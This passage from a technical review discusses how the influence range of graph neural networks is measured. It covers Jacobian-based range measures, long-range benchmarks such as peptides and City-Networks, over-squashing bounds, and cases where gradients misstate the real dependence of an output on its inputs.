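As printed, this rule works only if $L^1$ and $L^2$ have the same total weight. For three interactions of weight 1 at distances 1, 2 and 6, combining the first two and then adding the third gives $(1.5+6)/2 = 3.75$, but combining the last two and then adding the first gives $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$. If the weighting also includes each map's total weight, every order gives 3, as the formula does.

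The averaging rule also distinguishes the mean, which satisfies it, from $R_{90}$, which does not. If three quarters of the influence comes from one hop away and a quarter from five hops away, the rule gives a range of 2, while $R_{90}$ is 5. Someone who wants to know how far a network's influence extends may prefer a measure that breaks the rule, such as $R_{90}$.

For a trained network, Bamberger and colleagues replace the weights with the entries of the Jacobian. They take the derivatives at particular inputs and add their absolute values over all features. The uniqueness proof does not cover these two choices because it applies only to linear maps with one feature per node. For those maps, the measure agrees with the proven formula.

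### Hops or resistance

The formula works with any measure of distance. Hop distance is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the length of the shortest path, not on the number of paths. Two nodes are eight hops apart whether they are joined by one chain of eight edges or by a hundred such chains.

Resistance distance accounts for the other paths. It treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor and measures the resistance between the two nodes. When only one path joins them, this equals the number of hops. On a ring of 16 nodes, opposite nodes are eight hops apart, but two parallel routes of eight ohms each join them, so their resistance distance is 4. Within a graph, resistance distance is proportional to the average time a random walker takes to go from one node to the other and back. Bamberger and colleagues cite work suggesting that this commute time describes the movement of information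 in message-passing networks better than hops do.

A network's measured range can depend on whether distance is counted in hops or as resistance distance. Bamberger and colleagues measured both on a dataset of image graphs whose nodes have 5.65 edges on average. In hops, some networks had a range of about 10. In resistance distance, every network had a range below 1, because many parallel paths connect the nodes. After one epoch of training (one pass through the training data), a graph transformer had a much longer range in hops than two of the other networks, but about the same range in resistance distance. Later in training, the order of the networks and the link between range and accuracy were similar under both measures, so Bamberger and colleagues report range mainly in hops.

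Both distances are infinite between nodes that no path connects. About 1% of the molecules in a popular peptide dataset have disconnected parts, and attention in a graph transformer can still carry influence between them. Bamberger and colleagues set the distance between such parts to zero, so their measure counts this influence as local.

### Predictions about a whole graph

Some networks make one prediction for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule has a certain function. The first derivatives show how strongly each node affects the prediction, but there is no output node to measure distance from. Bamberger and colleagues therefore measure the distance between nodes whose features the network combines.

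They use second derivatives. The quantity $\partial^2 y/\partial x_u \partial x_v$ measures how much the effect of node $u$ on the prediction $y$ changes when the feature of node $v$ changes. If the network only adds up a separate contribution from each node, all these mixed derivatives are zero. For nodes with one feature each, the normalised graph-level range at $u$ is

$$\hat\eta_u(y) = \frac{\sum_v \left|\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u\,\partial x_v}\right| d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u\,\partial x_v}\right|}$$

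On the seven-node path, the prediction $y = x_1x_7$ gives node 1 a range of 6. The prediction $y = (x_1-x_7)^2$ uses the same two nodes but gives node 1 a range of 3, because its second derivatives are 2 for node 1 with itself and −2 for node 1 with node 7, which puts half the weight at distance zero. A graph-level range therefore depends on the form of the calculation as well as the distance between the nodes it combines.

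Second derivatives take a lot of computation for large graphs with many features, so Bamberger and colleagues substitute the ordinary range of the node states just before the network pools them into one vector for the whole graph. In an artificial task, the two measures followed similar trends during training.

### Tasks with a known range

A range measure is easiest to check on an artificial task whose range can be calculated. Bamberger and colleagues define three such tasks, all using inputs up to $k$ hops away. The first averages the inputs of nodes exactly $k$ hops away, the second averages those of all nodes within $k$ hops, and the third averages over direct neighbours $k$ times in a row. On a long path with $k=5$, their normalised ranges are 5, 2.7 and 1.9. Calling them all "five-hop tasks" describes their shared maximum distance but hides how differently they weight near and distant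 nodes.

The shape of the graph also limits the range. When Bamberger and colleagues repeated the neighbour-averaging task on random graphs with 100 nodes, the range grew much less than on a path, because few nodes in such a dense graph are far apart.

One experiment tested whether a trained network has the same range as its task. The task, five averaging steps on a path, had a range of 1.33. Linear graph convolutional networks of different depths, with residual connections, were trained on 500 sets of random node features. During training, the ranges of the deeper networks approached 1.33 and their errors became small. Shallow networks could not reach all the relevant inputs, so they had shorter ranges and larger errors.

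In networks with a virtual node, by contrast, the range started too long and fell toward the correct value as they learned the task. Bamberger and colleagues found the same pattern for a graph-level version of the task, whose target used squared differences between nodes so that the second derivatives would not be zero.

In these experiments, the networks that fit well were also the ones with the correct range. Bamberger and colleagues infer that the range of a well-trained network can be used as an estimate of the unknown range of a real task.

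### The Long Range Graph Benchmark

The tasks most often used to test long-range networks come from the *Long Range Graph Benchmark*, which Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues introduced in 2022. They argued that older test graphs were too small and their tasks too local. They argued that the new tasks depend on distant inputs because the graphs are large, the tasks require combining information from the whole graph, and knowledge of the subject supports it. For example, some properties of a peptide depend on its entire chain. They also found that graph transformers did better than message-passing networks, and took this as further evidence that the tasks are long-range.

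Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) then tested that last piece of evidence in *Where Did the Gap Go?* According to Bamberger and colleagues, the 2023 study found that tuning the training settings alone made the accuracy gap much smaller. On one of the peptide tasks, a plain graph convolutional network still had the best result, ahead of more elaborate designs. A gap in accuracy can reflect how carefully researchers tuned each network, so it is weak evidence about how far away the useful inputs are.

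Bamberger and colleagues measured the range directly. They used the training settings from Tönshoff and colleagues and compared six architectures:

- three message-passing networks: a graph convolutional network (GCN), GINE, and GatedGCN, which has learned gates on its edges;
- a GCN with a virtual node;
- GPS, which combines GatedGCN layers with global attention;
- a graph transformer with no message passing.

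All the networks had 6 to 10 layers and about 430,000 to 500,000 parameters. To save computing time, Bamberger and colleagues calculated the Jacobian for a random half of the output nodes and half of the features, on 500 validation graphs for the image task and 200 for each peptide task. They repeated the measurements with four random seeds and found little variation.

In the image task, each node is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and the network predicts what kind of object the patch belongs to. The range of all six networks increased during training, mostly in the first few epochs. The three message-passing networks settled at about 2–3 hops, and GPS and the graph transformer at about 10. Networks with longer ranges tended to score better. GPS had the best score, and adding a virtual node to the GCN lengthened its range and clearly improved its score. Bamberger and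 colleagues conclude that the task is "to some degree, long-range".

The two peptide tasks are to predict a molecule's function and measures of its structure. The range of the message-passing networks stayed near 1 hop from the first epoch onwards, and GINE's range fell on the structure task. GPS and the graph transformer had much longer ranges and the worst scores. Adding a virtual node lengthened the GCN's range but improved its score little or not at all. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that these tasks may be less long-range than people had assumed.

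Other researchers have since scored higher on the function task with networks that can carry information over long distances. Bamberger and colleagues point out that two of these designs also give special weight to nearby nodes. They think the improvement may come more from how the networks pass information than from how far they pass it.

The table gives averages for the image task and the peptide function task.

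| | Superpixels | Peptide function |
|---|---|---|
| Range of GCN, in hops | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Range of GPS, in hops | 9.2 | 19.1 |
| Hop distance between two nodes | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Largest hop distance in a graph | 27.6 | 57.0 |
| Edges per node | 5.65 | 2.04 |

In both tasks, the range of GPS is close to the average distance between two nodes. The range would equal this average if the network spread its influence evenly over the graph. Bamberger and colleagues conjecture that the attention weights are close to uniform, so the network adds something like a global average to its local calculation. Such an average may well help on the superpixel task. If the conjecture is right, a range of 9 hops would reflect the size of the graphs, not show that the network picks out particular distant patches.

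### City-Networks

Liang and colleagues wanted larger graphs and a task in which distant information was designed to matter, so they made *City-Networks* from the street maps of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London. The nodes are road junctions and the edges are the roads between them. The Paris graph has 114,000 nodes and the London graph 569,000. Crossing a graph takes at least 121 hops in Paris and 404 in London, compared with 19 in Cora, a common benchmark built from citations among 2,700 papers.

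The network has to predict how accessible each junction is. To label a junction, Liang and colleagues find the shortest road route to every junction within 16 hops of it and keep the length of the longest one. They then sort the junctions by this length into ten classes of equal size. The length tends to be long for junctions on motorways, where 16 hops can cover a long distance, and short for those in dense neighbourhoods.

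The task limits routes to 16 hops because, if they covered the whole city, a junction's coordinates would nearly determine the answer, as central junctions are closer to everything. With this limit, a simple neural network given only each junction's coordinates was right 12.5% of the time in Paris and 15.2% in Shanghai, compared with 10% for guessing. Given all 37 of the junction's features, but no information from other nodes beyond averages over its adjoining roads, it reached 25.5% and 28.4%. A 16-layer GCN reached 53.2% and 62.1%.

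Liang and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. Every graph network became more accurate with depth on all four cities. Accuracy gradually fell on Cora and a larger citation network, and rose only slightly on the superpixel graphs and on Amazon-Ratings, a graph of products that people buy together.

Deeper networks also have more parameters, so Liang and colleagues ran a second test in which all networks had 16 layers but received only the nodes within 2, 4, 8 or 16 hops of the junctions to be classified. Accuracy again rose with the number of hops, but hardly changed between 8 and 16. Liang and colleagues attribute this small change to processing 20,000 junctions at a time. The junctions' neighbourhoods overlapped, so a network meant to receive only nodes within eight hops could often use nodes further away. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if nodes 9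 to 16 hops away added little. The test shows that inputs more than a few hops away improve accuracy, but not that all 16 hops are necessary.

The influence measurements agree with this. The hop-wise curve drops quickly with distance on Cora and much more slowly on the cities. The table gives the mean distance $R$ for 16-layer networks. GraphSAGE and GCNII are message-passing networks, and GPS, Exphormer and SGFormer are graph transformers.

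| | Paris | Shanghai | London | Cora | Amazon-Ratings | Superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 4.86 | 5.55 | 6.09 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 3.38 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.92 | 5.73 | 5.97 | 2.37 | 1.80 | 2.99 |
| GCNII | 3.62 | 3.64 | 3.66 | 2.76 | 1.79 | 2.60 |
| GPS | 8.18 | 7.88 | – | 2.65 | 6.86 | 7.14 |
| Exphormer | 5.71 | 7.06 | 7.90 | 2.84 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| SGFormer | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.01 | 3.21 | 2.46 | – |

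Every network has a longer range on the city datasets than on the others, although the difference is sometimes small. SGFormer's range is about half a hop longer on Paris than on Cora.

None of the values is close to 16, and they need not be, because 16 hops is the largest distance that enters the label, while $R$ averages over all the influence, including that of nearby nodes.

$R$ may also be too low for graph transformers. Liang and colleagues add up influence only to a maximum number of hops, reasoning that the gradient is zero beyond it. This is true of a message-passing network with no more layers than that maximum, but global attention can connect a junction to any other in the city.

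### From a network's range to a task's range

A range describes one trained network. Bamberger and colleagues and Liang and colleagues also use it to draw conclusions about tasks, which requires a further inference. If a network solves a task almost perfectly, must its range match the task's?

One of Liang and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the distances at which a network shows the most influence don't always match the distance of the information it needs. They used the ring task described earlier, with the source of the label eight hops away. GCN, GraphSAGE and Exphormer all reached 100% accuracy. In GCN and GraphSAGE, nodes eight hops away had a strong influence, as expected. In Exphormer, nodes in the first few hops had more influence than those further out, even though the nearer nodes carry no information about the label.

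Liang and colleagues explain that Exphormer adds long-distance connections, which turn the problem into a short-range one for the network. But they counted hops on the original ring, where the source is eight hops away, so this explanation is incomplete. All the nodes other than the source have the same constant features in every example. Fitting the examples therefore doesn't require the network to keep its derivatives with respect to those features small, and two networks can give the same outputs on every example but have different Jacobians. In Bamberger and colleagues' test, the features were random numbers that varied independently at every node, so networks that gave the same outputs could differ much less in their Jacobians.

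Networks trained on real data are also imperfect. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect network gives neither a unique nor an exact estimate of a task's range, and that an architecture can favour certain ranges. They therefore rely on the correlation between range and score across architectures, which they call a useful heuristic.

That correlation is based on only six architectures. On the superpixel task, the three message-passing networks differ in range by about a hop, so most of the pattern comes from the contrast between them and the networks with global connections. The two groups also differ in other ways. GPS and the graph transformer use attention, and they received different extra features describing each node's position in the graph. These features can carry information about distant parts of the graph, which a derivative with respect to the ordinary node features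 does not measure.

Comparing the GCN with and without a virtual node is cleanest, because the rest of the design stays the same. The virtual node helped on the superpixels and did little for the peptides, in line with Bamberger and colleagues' conclusions. But it changes more than the distance between nodes, since it also gives every node a summary of the whole graph.

Their additional tests show that range and accuracy do not always increase together. On Amazon-Ratings and on Roman-Empire, another dataset whose linked nodes tend to have different labels, adding a virtual node to a GCN lengthened its range without improving its accuracy. A network with attention restricted to direct neighbours was clearly more accurate than the GCN, with almost the same range. On Cora, a graph transformer's range started long and fell to about one hop during training, which shows that global attention does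 not force a network to be long-range.

The ranges in the table above also vary greatly between networks trained on the same task. On the superpixels, they run from 1.42 hops for Exphormer to 7.14 for GPS, though both are graph transformers. Depth also has a large effect. When Liang and colleagues increased the GCN from 16 to 64 layers, its range on the same citation task, Cora, rose from 2.56 to 5.17 hops, more than the 16-layer network's range in Paris. On the cities, GCN and GraphSAGE became less accurate beyond 16 layers, while their ranges grew.

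The peptide result is also limited because Bamberger and colleagues measured the range before pooling. Suppose a network leaves each node's feature unchanged, averages the features over the whole graph and squares the result. Its range before pooling is zero. However, the squared average multiplies every node's feature by every other node's, so the graph-level range at one end of the seven-node path is 3 hops. A peptide network can likewise detect small local patterns, pool them and then respond to a combination of patterns from opposite ends of the molecule. The finding that node states depend on inputs about one hop away is compatible with this, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that exchanging information over long distances *before* pooling did not help these networks.

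Bamberger and colleagues give two reasons for stopping there. Second derivatives were too computationally demanding, and the layers after message passing were standard in all six networks, so they wanted to isolate the effect of the graph layers. They leave using second derivatives on real benchmarks to future work.

A range of one hop may also be partly due to the architecture. Peptide graphs resemble paths, and averaging each node on a path with its two neighbours six times gives a mean distance of only 1.6 hops. A six-layer GCN would have to differ considerably from plain averaging to rely mainly on distant atoms, so its short range is weak evidence that distant atoms do not matter.

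Liang and colleagues say that their measure faithfully describes how a network uses distant information but gives a biased estimate of the range of the task. They add that absolute derivatives can overstate the influence of inputs whose effects cancel, and that the calculation becomes impractical on large, dense graphs, where a few hops reach most of the nodes. The calculation ran out of memory with GPS on the larger citation network.

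They still consider their comparison of datasets valid because they compare the same architecture at the same depth. This controls for the network's design but not for the graph's shape. On an infinite square grid, 16 rounds of averaging over neighbours give a mean distance of about 4.5 hops without any training. The trained GCNs had ranges of 4.9 to 6.1 hops on the road networks, so much of their range could come from depth and the layout of the streets. Measuring the same GCNs on these graphs before training would show how much the task adds to their range.

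Another option is to build tasks that provably need distant inputs. Mathys, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) propose a physics-based benchmark of this kind in *LRIM*. They argue that existing benchmarks either cannot guarantee that their tasks depend on long-range information or have other limitations.

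## What a weak gradient from a distant node does and does not diagnose

A weak gradient from a distant node can have several causes, and some of them are not failures. Researchers often blame over-squashing, the loss of sensitivity to distant nodes when many signals have to fit into fixed-size vectors or pass along few paths. Finder and colleagues, for example, present their multi-scale network, which widens the effective receptive field, as a remedy for over-squashing.

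### The tree task

Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, proposed a bottleneck to explain why graph networks do badly on tasks with distant inputs. The number of nodes that can affect a given node's state can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while each node's state vector stays the same length.

They tested this on a binary tree whose edges all point towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and a different number of extra neighbours. The root has extra neighbours too, and the network must output the letter of the leaf that has the same number of them. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from example to example, so information about every leaf has to reach the root.

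At depth 4, a GCN fitted only 70% of its training examples, while a graph attention network still fitted all of them. At depth 5, every network made errors on the training data. Overfitting cannot explain such errors. Alon and Yahav suggest that attention helps because it lets the root ignore one of its two children in the last step, so one vector has to hold information about only half the leaves.

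They also calculate how long the vector must be. If it has $d$ numbers of 32 bits each, it can distinguish all possible arrangements of the letters in a tree of depth $r$ only if

$$2^{32d} > \frac{(2^r)!}{2^{2^r-1}}$$

The right-hand side counts the orders of the $2^r$ leaves, ignoring swaps between siblings. With $d=32$, as in the experiment, a perfect fit is possible up to depth 7. At depth 5 the arrangements need only about 87 of the vector's 1,024 bits, yet the networks failed, so the difficulty must lie in learning to use the available capacity. Alon and Yahav acknowledge that training may not find a solution that exists.

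In networks that other researchers had already tuned, connecting every pair of nodes in the last layer cut the error on a real dataset of small molecules by 42% on average. The original networks had enough layers to span at least 90% of the molecules, and neither using ten layers nor doubling the length of the vectors came close to the same gain. This is good evidence that distant atoms had trouble exchanging information, but it doesn't show that compression was the reason, because direct connections also make training easier and give every atom a summary of the whole molecule.

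### A bound on influence

Alon and Yahav had no direct measure of over-squashing. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proposed the derivative of one node's state with respect to another node's input. They write a layer as

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \phi_\ell\Big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \sum_j \hat a_{ij}\,\psi_\ell\big(h_i^{(\ell)},h_j^{(\ell)}\big)\Big)$$

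Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state of node $i$ after $\ell$ layers, which they treat as a single number for simplicity. The function $\psi_\ell$ computes messages, and $\phi_\ell$ updates the state. The fixed weight $\hat a_{ij}$ is $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$ if $j$ is node $i$ itself or one of its neighbours, and zero otherwise, where $d_i$ is the number of edges at $i$. These weights form the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$.

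Suppose node $s$ is exactly $r+1$ hops from node $i$, and the network has $r+1$ layers. By the chain rule, $x_s$ can affect the final state of $i$ through the previous state of $i$ or through the previous states of its neighbours. The first route contributes nothing, because $r$ layers are too few for $x_s$ to reach $i$. This leaves

$$\frac{\partial h_i^{(r+1)}}{\partial x_s} = \partial_2\phi_r \sum_j \hat a_{ij}\, \partial_2\psi_r\, \frac{\partial h_j^{(r)}}{\partial x_s}$$

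where $\partial_2$ is the derivative with respect to a function's second argument. If the derivatives of $\phi$ never exceed $\alpha$ in size, and those of $\psi$ never exceed $\beta$, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial h_i^{(r+1)}}{\partial x_s}\right| \le \alpha\beta \sum_j \hat a_{ij} \left|\frac{\partial h_j^{(r)}}{\partial x_s}\right|$$

Only neighbours that are $r$ hops from $s$ contribute to this sum, so the same step applies to them with one layer fewer. After $r+1$ steps, only the inputs remain, and $\partial x_j/\partial x_s$ is 1 for $j=s$ and 0 for every other node. The weights along each route multiply, and adding up the routes gives an entry of a power of $\hat A$:

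$$\big|\partial h_i^{(r+1)}/\partial x_s\big| \;\le\; (\hat A^{r+1})_{is}\,(\alpha\beta)^{r+1}$$

The first factor depends on the graph and the second on the network. The true influence is usually smaller than the bound, because most derivatives are below their maximum and routes with opposite signs can cancel.

Topping and colleagues also show that an edge makes the graph factor small if it bridges two neighbourhoods with few other connections between them. A node at one end of such an edge has little influence, on average, on many of the nodes just beyond the other end. They describe these edges as having strongly negative curvature.

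### The same weight on a path and in a tree

The bound applies to one pair of nodes at a time, which can mislead when many nodes are equally far away. In a binary tree of depth 10 where each parent's state is the average of its two children's states, every step towards the root halves a leaf's weight, so each leaf has a weight of only 1/1,024 at the root. But there are 1,024 leaves, so their weights add up to 1 and the root's state depends entirely on them.

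On the ten-layer path without self-loops, each of the two outermost nodes also has a weight of 1/1,024.

| | Path, ten layers | Tree, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes of ten steps | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Different nodes where they end | 11 | 1,024 |
| Influence of one node ten hops away | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Influence of all nodes ten hops away | 0.2% | 100% |
| Mean distance of the influence | 2.5 hops | 10 hops |

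The derivative for a single distant node cannot distinguish these two cases, even though the output depends very little on the most distant inputs in the path and entirely on them in the tree.

Whether a gradient of 1/1,024 is too small depends on the task. It is exactly right if the correct answer is the average of the 1,024 leaves. If the answer is the value of one particular leaf, the network has to separate that leaf from the 1,023 others, which averaging cannot do.

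Information about individual leaves can disappear even when the gradients are large, so larger derivatives would not solve the problem. If each parent adds up its children instead of averaging them, the root's derivative with respect to every leaf is 1. But the root holds only the sum, so swapping two leaves does not change it. In Alon and Yahav's experiment, GIN, a network that adds up neighbours' states, also failed to fit the tree of depth 4.

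### Width, depth and the shape of the graph

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended the bound to state vectors of $p$ numbers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_v^{(m)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\right\|_{L_1} \le (c_\sigma w p)^m\,(S^m)_{vu}$$

The network has $m$ layers, $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of its nonlinear function, and $w$ is the largest entry in its weight matrices. The matrix $S$ combines the weight a node gives its own state with the weights it gives its neighbours.

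Making the vectors wider raises the bound by the same factor for every pair of nodes, so distant nodes gain nothing relative to near ones. Still, wider GCNs succeeded in copying a label over longer distances across a graph. Di Giovanni and colleagues warn that the extra sensitivity can also lead to overfitting.

Adding layers helps less. When the number of layers is close to the distance between two nodes that few routes connect, the bound falls exponentially with that distance unless the weights or vectors are large. With far more layers, and under certain conditions on the weights, the gradients used in training shrink exponentially with depth, which makes the network hard to train. Di Giovanni and colleagues conjecture that on some tasks no number of layers is enough.

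They find that the graph's shape matters most. They define a quantity that is large when two nodes are much more sensitive to their own earlier states than to each other's. On average, it lies between two multiples of the nodes' commute time, which is proportional to their resistance distance. Adding layers does not remove this obstacle. Like the random-walk results described earlier, the proof assumes that all paths through the network are equally likely to be active.

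Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, reached a similar conclusion using resistance distance. Their bound covers any two nodes $u$ and $v$ and any number of layers $r$, provided the graph is not bipartite (its nodes do not split into two groups with edges only between the groups):

$$\big\|\partial h_u^{(r)}/\partial x_v\big\| \;\le\; d_{\max}\,(2\alpha\beta)^r\Big(\frac{K}{d_{\min}} - \frac{R_{u,v}}{2}\Big), \qquad K = r+1+\frac{\mu^{r+1}}{1-\mu}$$

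Here $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the larger and smaller of the two nodes' edge counts, and $R_{u,v}$ is the resistance distance between the nodes. The number $\mu$ is below 1 and depends on the whole graph. It is close to 1 when repeated averaging takes many steps to even out differences between nodes. A higher resistance lowers the bound.

### What an upper bound leaves open

A tiny upper bound on influence means the influence is tiny, but under a large bound the influence can still be any size up to that bound. The formula from Black and colleagues is an upper bound, so it does not imply that nodes with low resistance between them influence each other more, although they take it to suggest this.

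The bound can be much larger than the actual influence. Suppose two nodes are eight hops apart on a ring of 17 nodes, and each layer averages a node's two neighbours. Only one eight-step route connects them, so after eight layers the influence is $2^{-8}$, or about 0.004. Their resistance distance is 4.2 and $\alpha=\beta=1$, so the bound is about 14,000. Setting the resistance to zero would raise the bound by only 8%.

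Several methods nevertheless use such quantities to decide where to add edges to a graph, which is called rewiring. Black and colleagues add edges that reduce the total resistance. This improved accuracy more than a method based on curvature, and about as much as one based on another measure of connectivity. *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring* (2026) still relies on the same bound, though it claims only that lower resistance *allows* information to flow better. *Position* (2026), a critical paper, found no consistent gain in accuracy from reducing over-squashing. Even where accuracy improves, the new edges may have helped in some other way, so one would also have to measure whether distant nodes gained influence.

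### Other causes of a weak gradient

The simplest alternative explanation is that the network has fewer layers than there are hops between the two nodes. The derivative is then exactly zero, and one can check for this by counting the hops.

Vanishing gradients are harder to recognise. The term usually refers to the gradients of the training error with respect to the weights, but these contain the same product of layer-by-layer derivatives as an input-gradient map. Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, work out how much a GCN layer without a nonlinear function shrinks signals. The layer's Jacobian has squared singular values

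$$\lambda_i^2\,\mu_j$$

where $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix and $\mu_j$ is an eigenvalue of $WW^\top$, for the learned matrix $W$. A singular value is the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks one particular pattern of node states. No $\lambda_i$ is larger than 1 in size, so the graph never amplifies a pattern and shrinks most of them. If $\lambda_i=0.7$ and $\mu_j=1$, only 2.8% of the pattern is left after ten layers.

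This analysis describes networks before training, and training can change the learned matrices. As a remedy, Arroyo and colleagues let each layer carry over almost all of the previous state. They found over-squashing easiest to reduce when they combined this change with rewiring.

If the gradient shrinks equally for all nodes, dividing each node's gradient by the total hides the change, so checking for vanishing gradients requires the raw derivatives. If the output node's influence on itself has collapsed along with the other nodes' influence, distance is probably not the main cause. This check doesn't fully separate the effect of distance from general shrinkage, because the graph shrinks some patterns faster than others.

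The pattern with $\lambda_i=1$ does not shrink, and a node's state in that pattern depends only on its number of edges. As the other patterns shrink, the nodes become harder to tell apart. This is over-smoothing, which Arroyo and colleagues link directly to vanishing gradients. In a network that only averages, over-smoothing makes the map uniformly dim instead of bright around the output node. If the graph has 10,000 nodes that all have the same number of edges, each ends up with 0.01% of the influence, wherever it is in the graph.

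A weak gradient can also arise because the task depends only on nearby nodes. A good network should then ignore the rest, and Di Giovanni and colleagues note that low sensitivity to distant nodes can be an advantage. The one-hop ranges measured on the peptide tasks may be an example. Alternatively, the task may require distant inputs, but the network may have learned a local shortcut that works on most of the training data. Alon and Yahav suspect this is common on public datasets.

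### One word for several problems

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, argue that researchers should stop using the word "over-squashing" because it covers at least two different problems. A *computational bottleneck* arises when a node receives too many messages. They measure it by counting all the routes along which messages reach the node, including routes that visit the same neighbour more than once. A *topological bottleneck* is a narrow connection between parts of the graph, and it exists regardless of what network is run on the graph.

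A computational bottleneck and a topological bottleneck can each occur without the other. A node with thousands of neighbours has a computational bottleneck after a single layer, even if the task needs nothing from further away. Two small groups of nodes joined by one edge have a topological bottleneck, but few messages if the model has few layers. The remedies can also conflict. Adding edges to widen a narrow connection creates more messages, and removing messages can cut off the only route between two groups.

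Their main example of low sensitivity without a topological bottleneck is a square grid. Ten layers of averaging over four neighbours create about a million routes from the output node, which end at only 121 nodes. The node five steps to the right and five steps up has an influence of just 0.02% on the output node.

The example supports Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica's point, but some details are doubtful. They state that the resistance between opposite corners grows linearly with the size of the grid, but on a square grid it grows only logarithmically, because the number of parallel routes also increases. Whether a grid has a topological bottleneck also depends on the definition. A grid has zero curvature, so by that measure it has no bottleneck. Another common measure divides the number of edges between two halves of a graph by the number of edge ends in one half. For a grid of 100 by 100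 nodes this is about 0.005, which is low enough to count as a bottleneck. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica acknowledge that no definition is generally accepted.

They are equally sceptical about over-smoothing. On the citation graph Cora, a standard measure of the differences between neighbouring states fell with depth in a GCN but rose when they doubled the weights. Doubling the weights only rescales the states, so it should not affect accuracy. They also cite work by Errica and colleagues in which networks that learn which messages to filter out became less sensitive and performed better, so a drop in sensitivity is not always a fault.

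Bianchi is also cautious about diagnosing over-squashing from a gradient. He thinks a weak response to distant nodes within the support may be consistent with over-squashing but does not identify its mechanism.

### The case for measuring sensitivity

The best reply is that the derivative measures a symptom, which is useful to know even when its cause is unknown. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the derivative as the measure researchers typically consider closest to the definition of over-squashing. If a task requires a node to respond to small changes in a distant input, and the bound shows that it barely can, the network will fail whether the cause is a narrow bridge or too many messages.

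Controlled experiments can also rule out some rival causes. Di Giovanni and colleagues used the label-copying task, which cannot be solved without the distant node, and gave each network exactly as many layers as there were hops to that node. They compared three graphs. At ten hops, the graph factor in the bound for a GCN is 0.026 for a ring with extra crossing edges, 0.002 for a plain ring, and 0.00014 for a tightly connected cluster with a path attached. Accuracy followed the same order. With the same architecture and distance, a network could reach perfect accuracy on one graph and do no better than guessing on another, so depth alone cannot explain the failures.

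*How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (2023) describes a similar test on molecules. The networks had 11 layers, enough to combine information from any two atoms. Their error rose with the commute time between the atoms whose information they had to combine. This is weaker evidence about bottlenecks, because molecules resemble trees, and commute time in a tree grows in proportion to hop distance.

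Both tests work because the researchers chose the task and knew which distant inputs it required. With an ordinary dataset, they would not know this and would also have to decide how small a derivative is too small. Di Giovanni and colleagues concede that the threshold depends on how finely the network's final step can distinguish between states, which their analysis leaves out. In the tree of averages, a final step that multiplies the root's state by 1,024 would raise each leaf's derivative from 1/1,024 to 1 without adding any information.

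## Cases where the gradient and real dependence disagree

A gradient map covers only tiny changes around one input, but its readers usually want to know whether the prediction would change if a distant node had some other plausible value. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) notes that gradient methods treat sensitivity as a measure of importance, although the two can differ. A few small functions show how much they can differ. In most of them, the output $y$ at node 1 of the seven-node path depends on $x_2$, one hop away, and $x_7$, six hops away.

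### No gradient but a large effect

Take the function

$$y = x_2 + 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_7)$$

at $x_2=1$ and $x_7=2$, where $y=2$. The input of the ReLU is −1, so its output is zero and stays zero if $x_7$ changes slightly. The derivative is 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_7$, and a map puts all the influence one hop away. Yet setting $x_7$ to 0 lowers $y$ from 2 to 1, exactly as much as setting $x_2$ to 0 does.

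This effect is called saturation. The output rises as $x_7$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the derivative describes only the flat part. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the same ReLU term as an example and credits it to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

Two inputs can also saturate an output together. *Imbalanced Node Classification Beyond Homophilic Assumption* (2023) criticises a gradient-based score for node features using an example that, adapted to the path, becomes $y = \max(0,\, 1 - x_2 - x_7)$. If both inputs are 1, then $y=0$ and both derivatives are zero. Setting only one input to 0 leaves $y$ at 0, but setting both to 0 raises it to 1. Removing one node at a time would therefore miss this dependence too. A network could behave this way if two nodes carry the same warning and either is enough to bring the output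 to 0.

The gradient of a maximum is zero for every input except the largest. Let $y = \max(x_2, x_7)$ with $x_2 = 3$ and $x_7 = 2.9$, where node 2 is one hop away and node 7 is six. All the gradient goes to $x_2$, but setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers $y$ by only 0.1, because $y$ then equals $x_7$. If $x_7$ rises to 3.1 instead, $y$ again changes by only 0.1, but all the gradient moves to $x_7$.

Baldassarre and Azizpour discuss this problem for layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs, layer by layer, instead of using derivatives. One remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which gives every input some credit. But when there are many inputs, most of the credit can go to unimportant ones. For example, if credit is proportional to the square of each message, two messages of size 1 together get only 17% of it when there are also a thousand messages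 of size 0.1. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest searching for the inputs that would have led to a similar prediction had they been the maximum, and giving credit only to those. In the example with 3 and 2.9, both nodes would qualify.

### A large gradient but almost no effect

The opposite error occurs when the output has a small but steep ripple:

$$y = x_2 + 0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_7)$$

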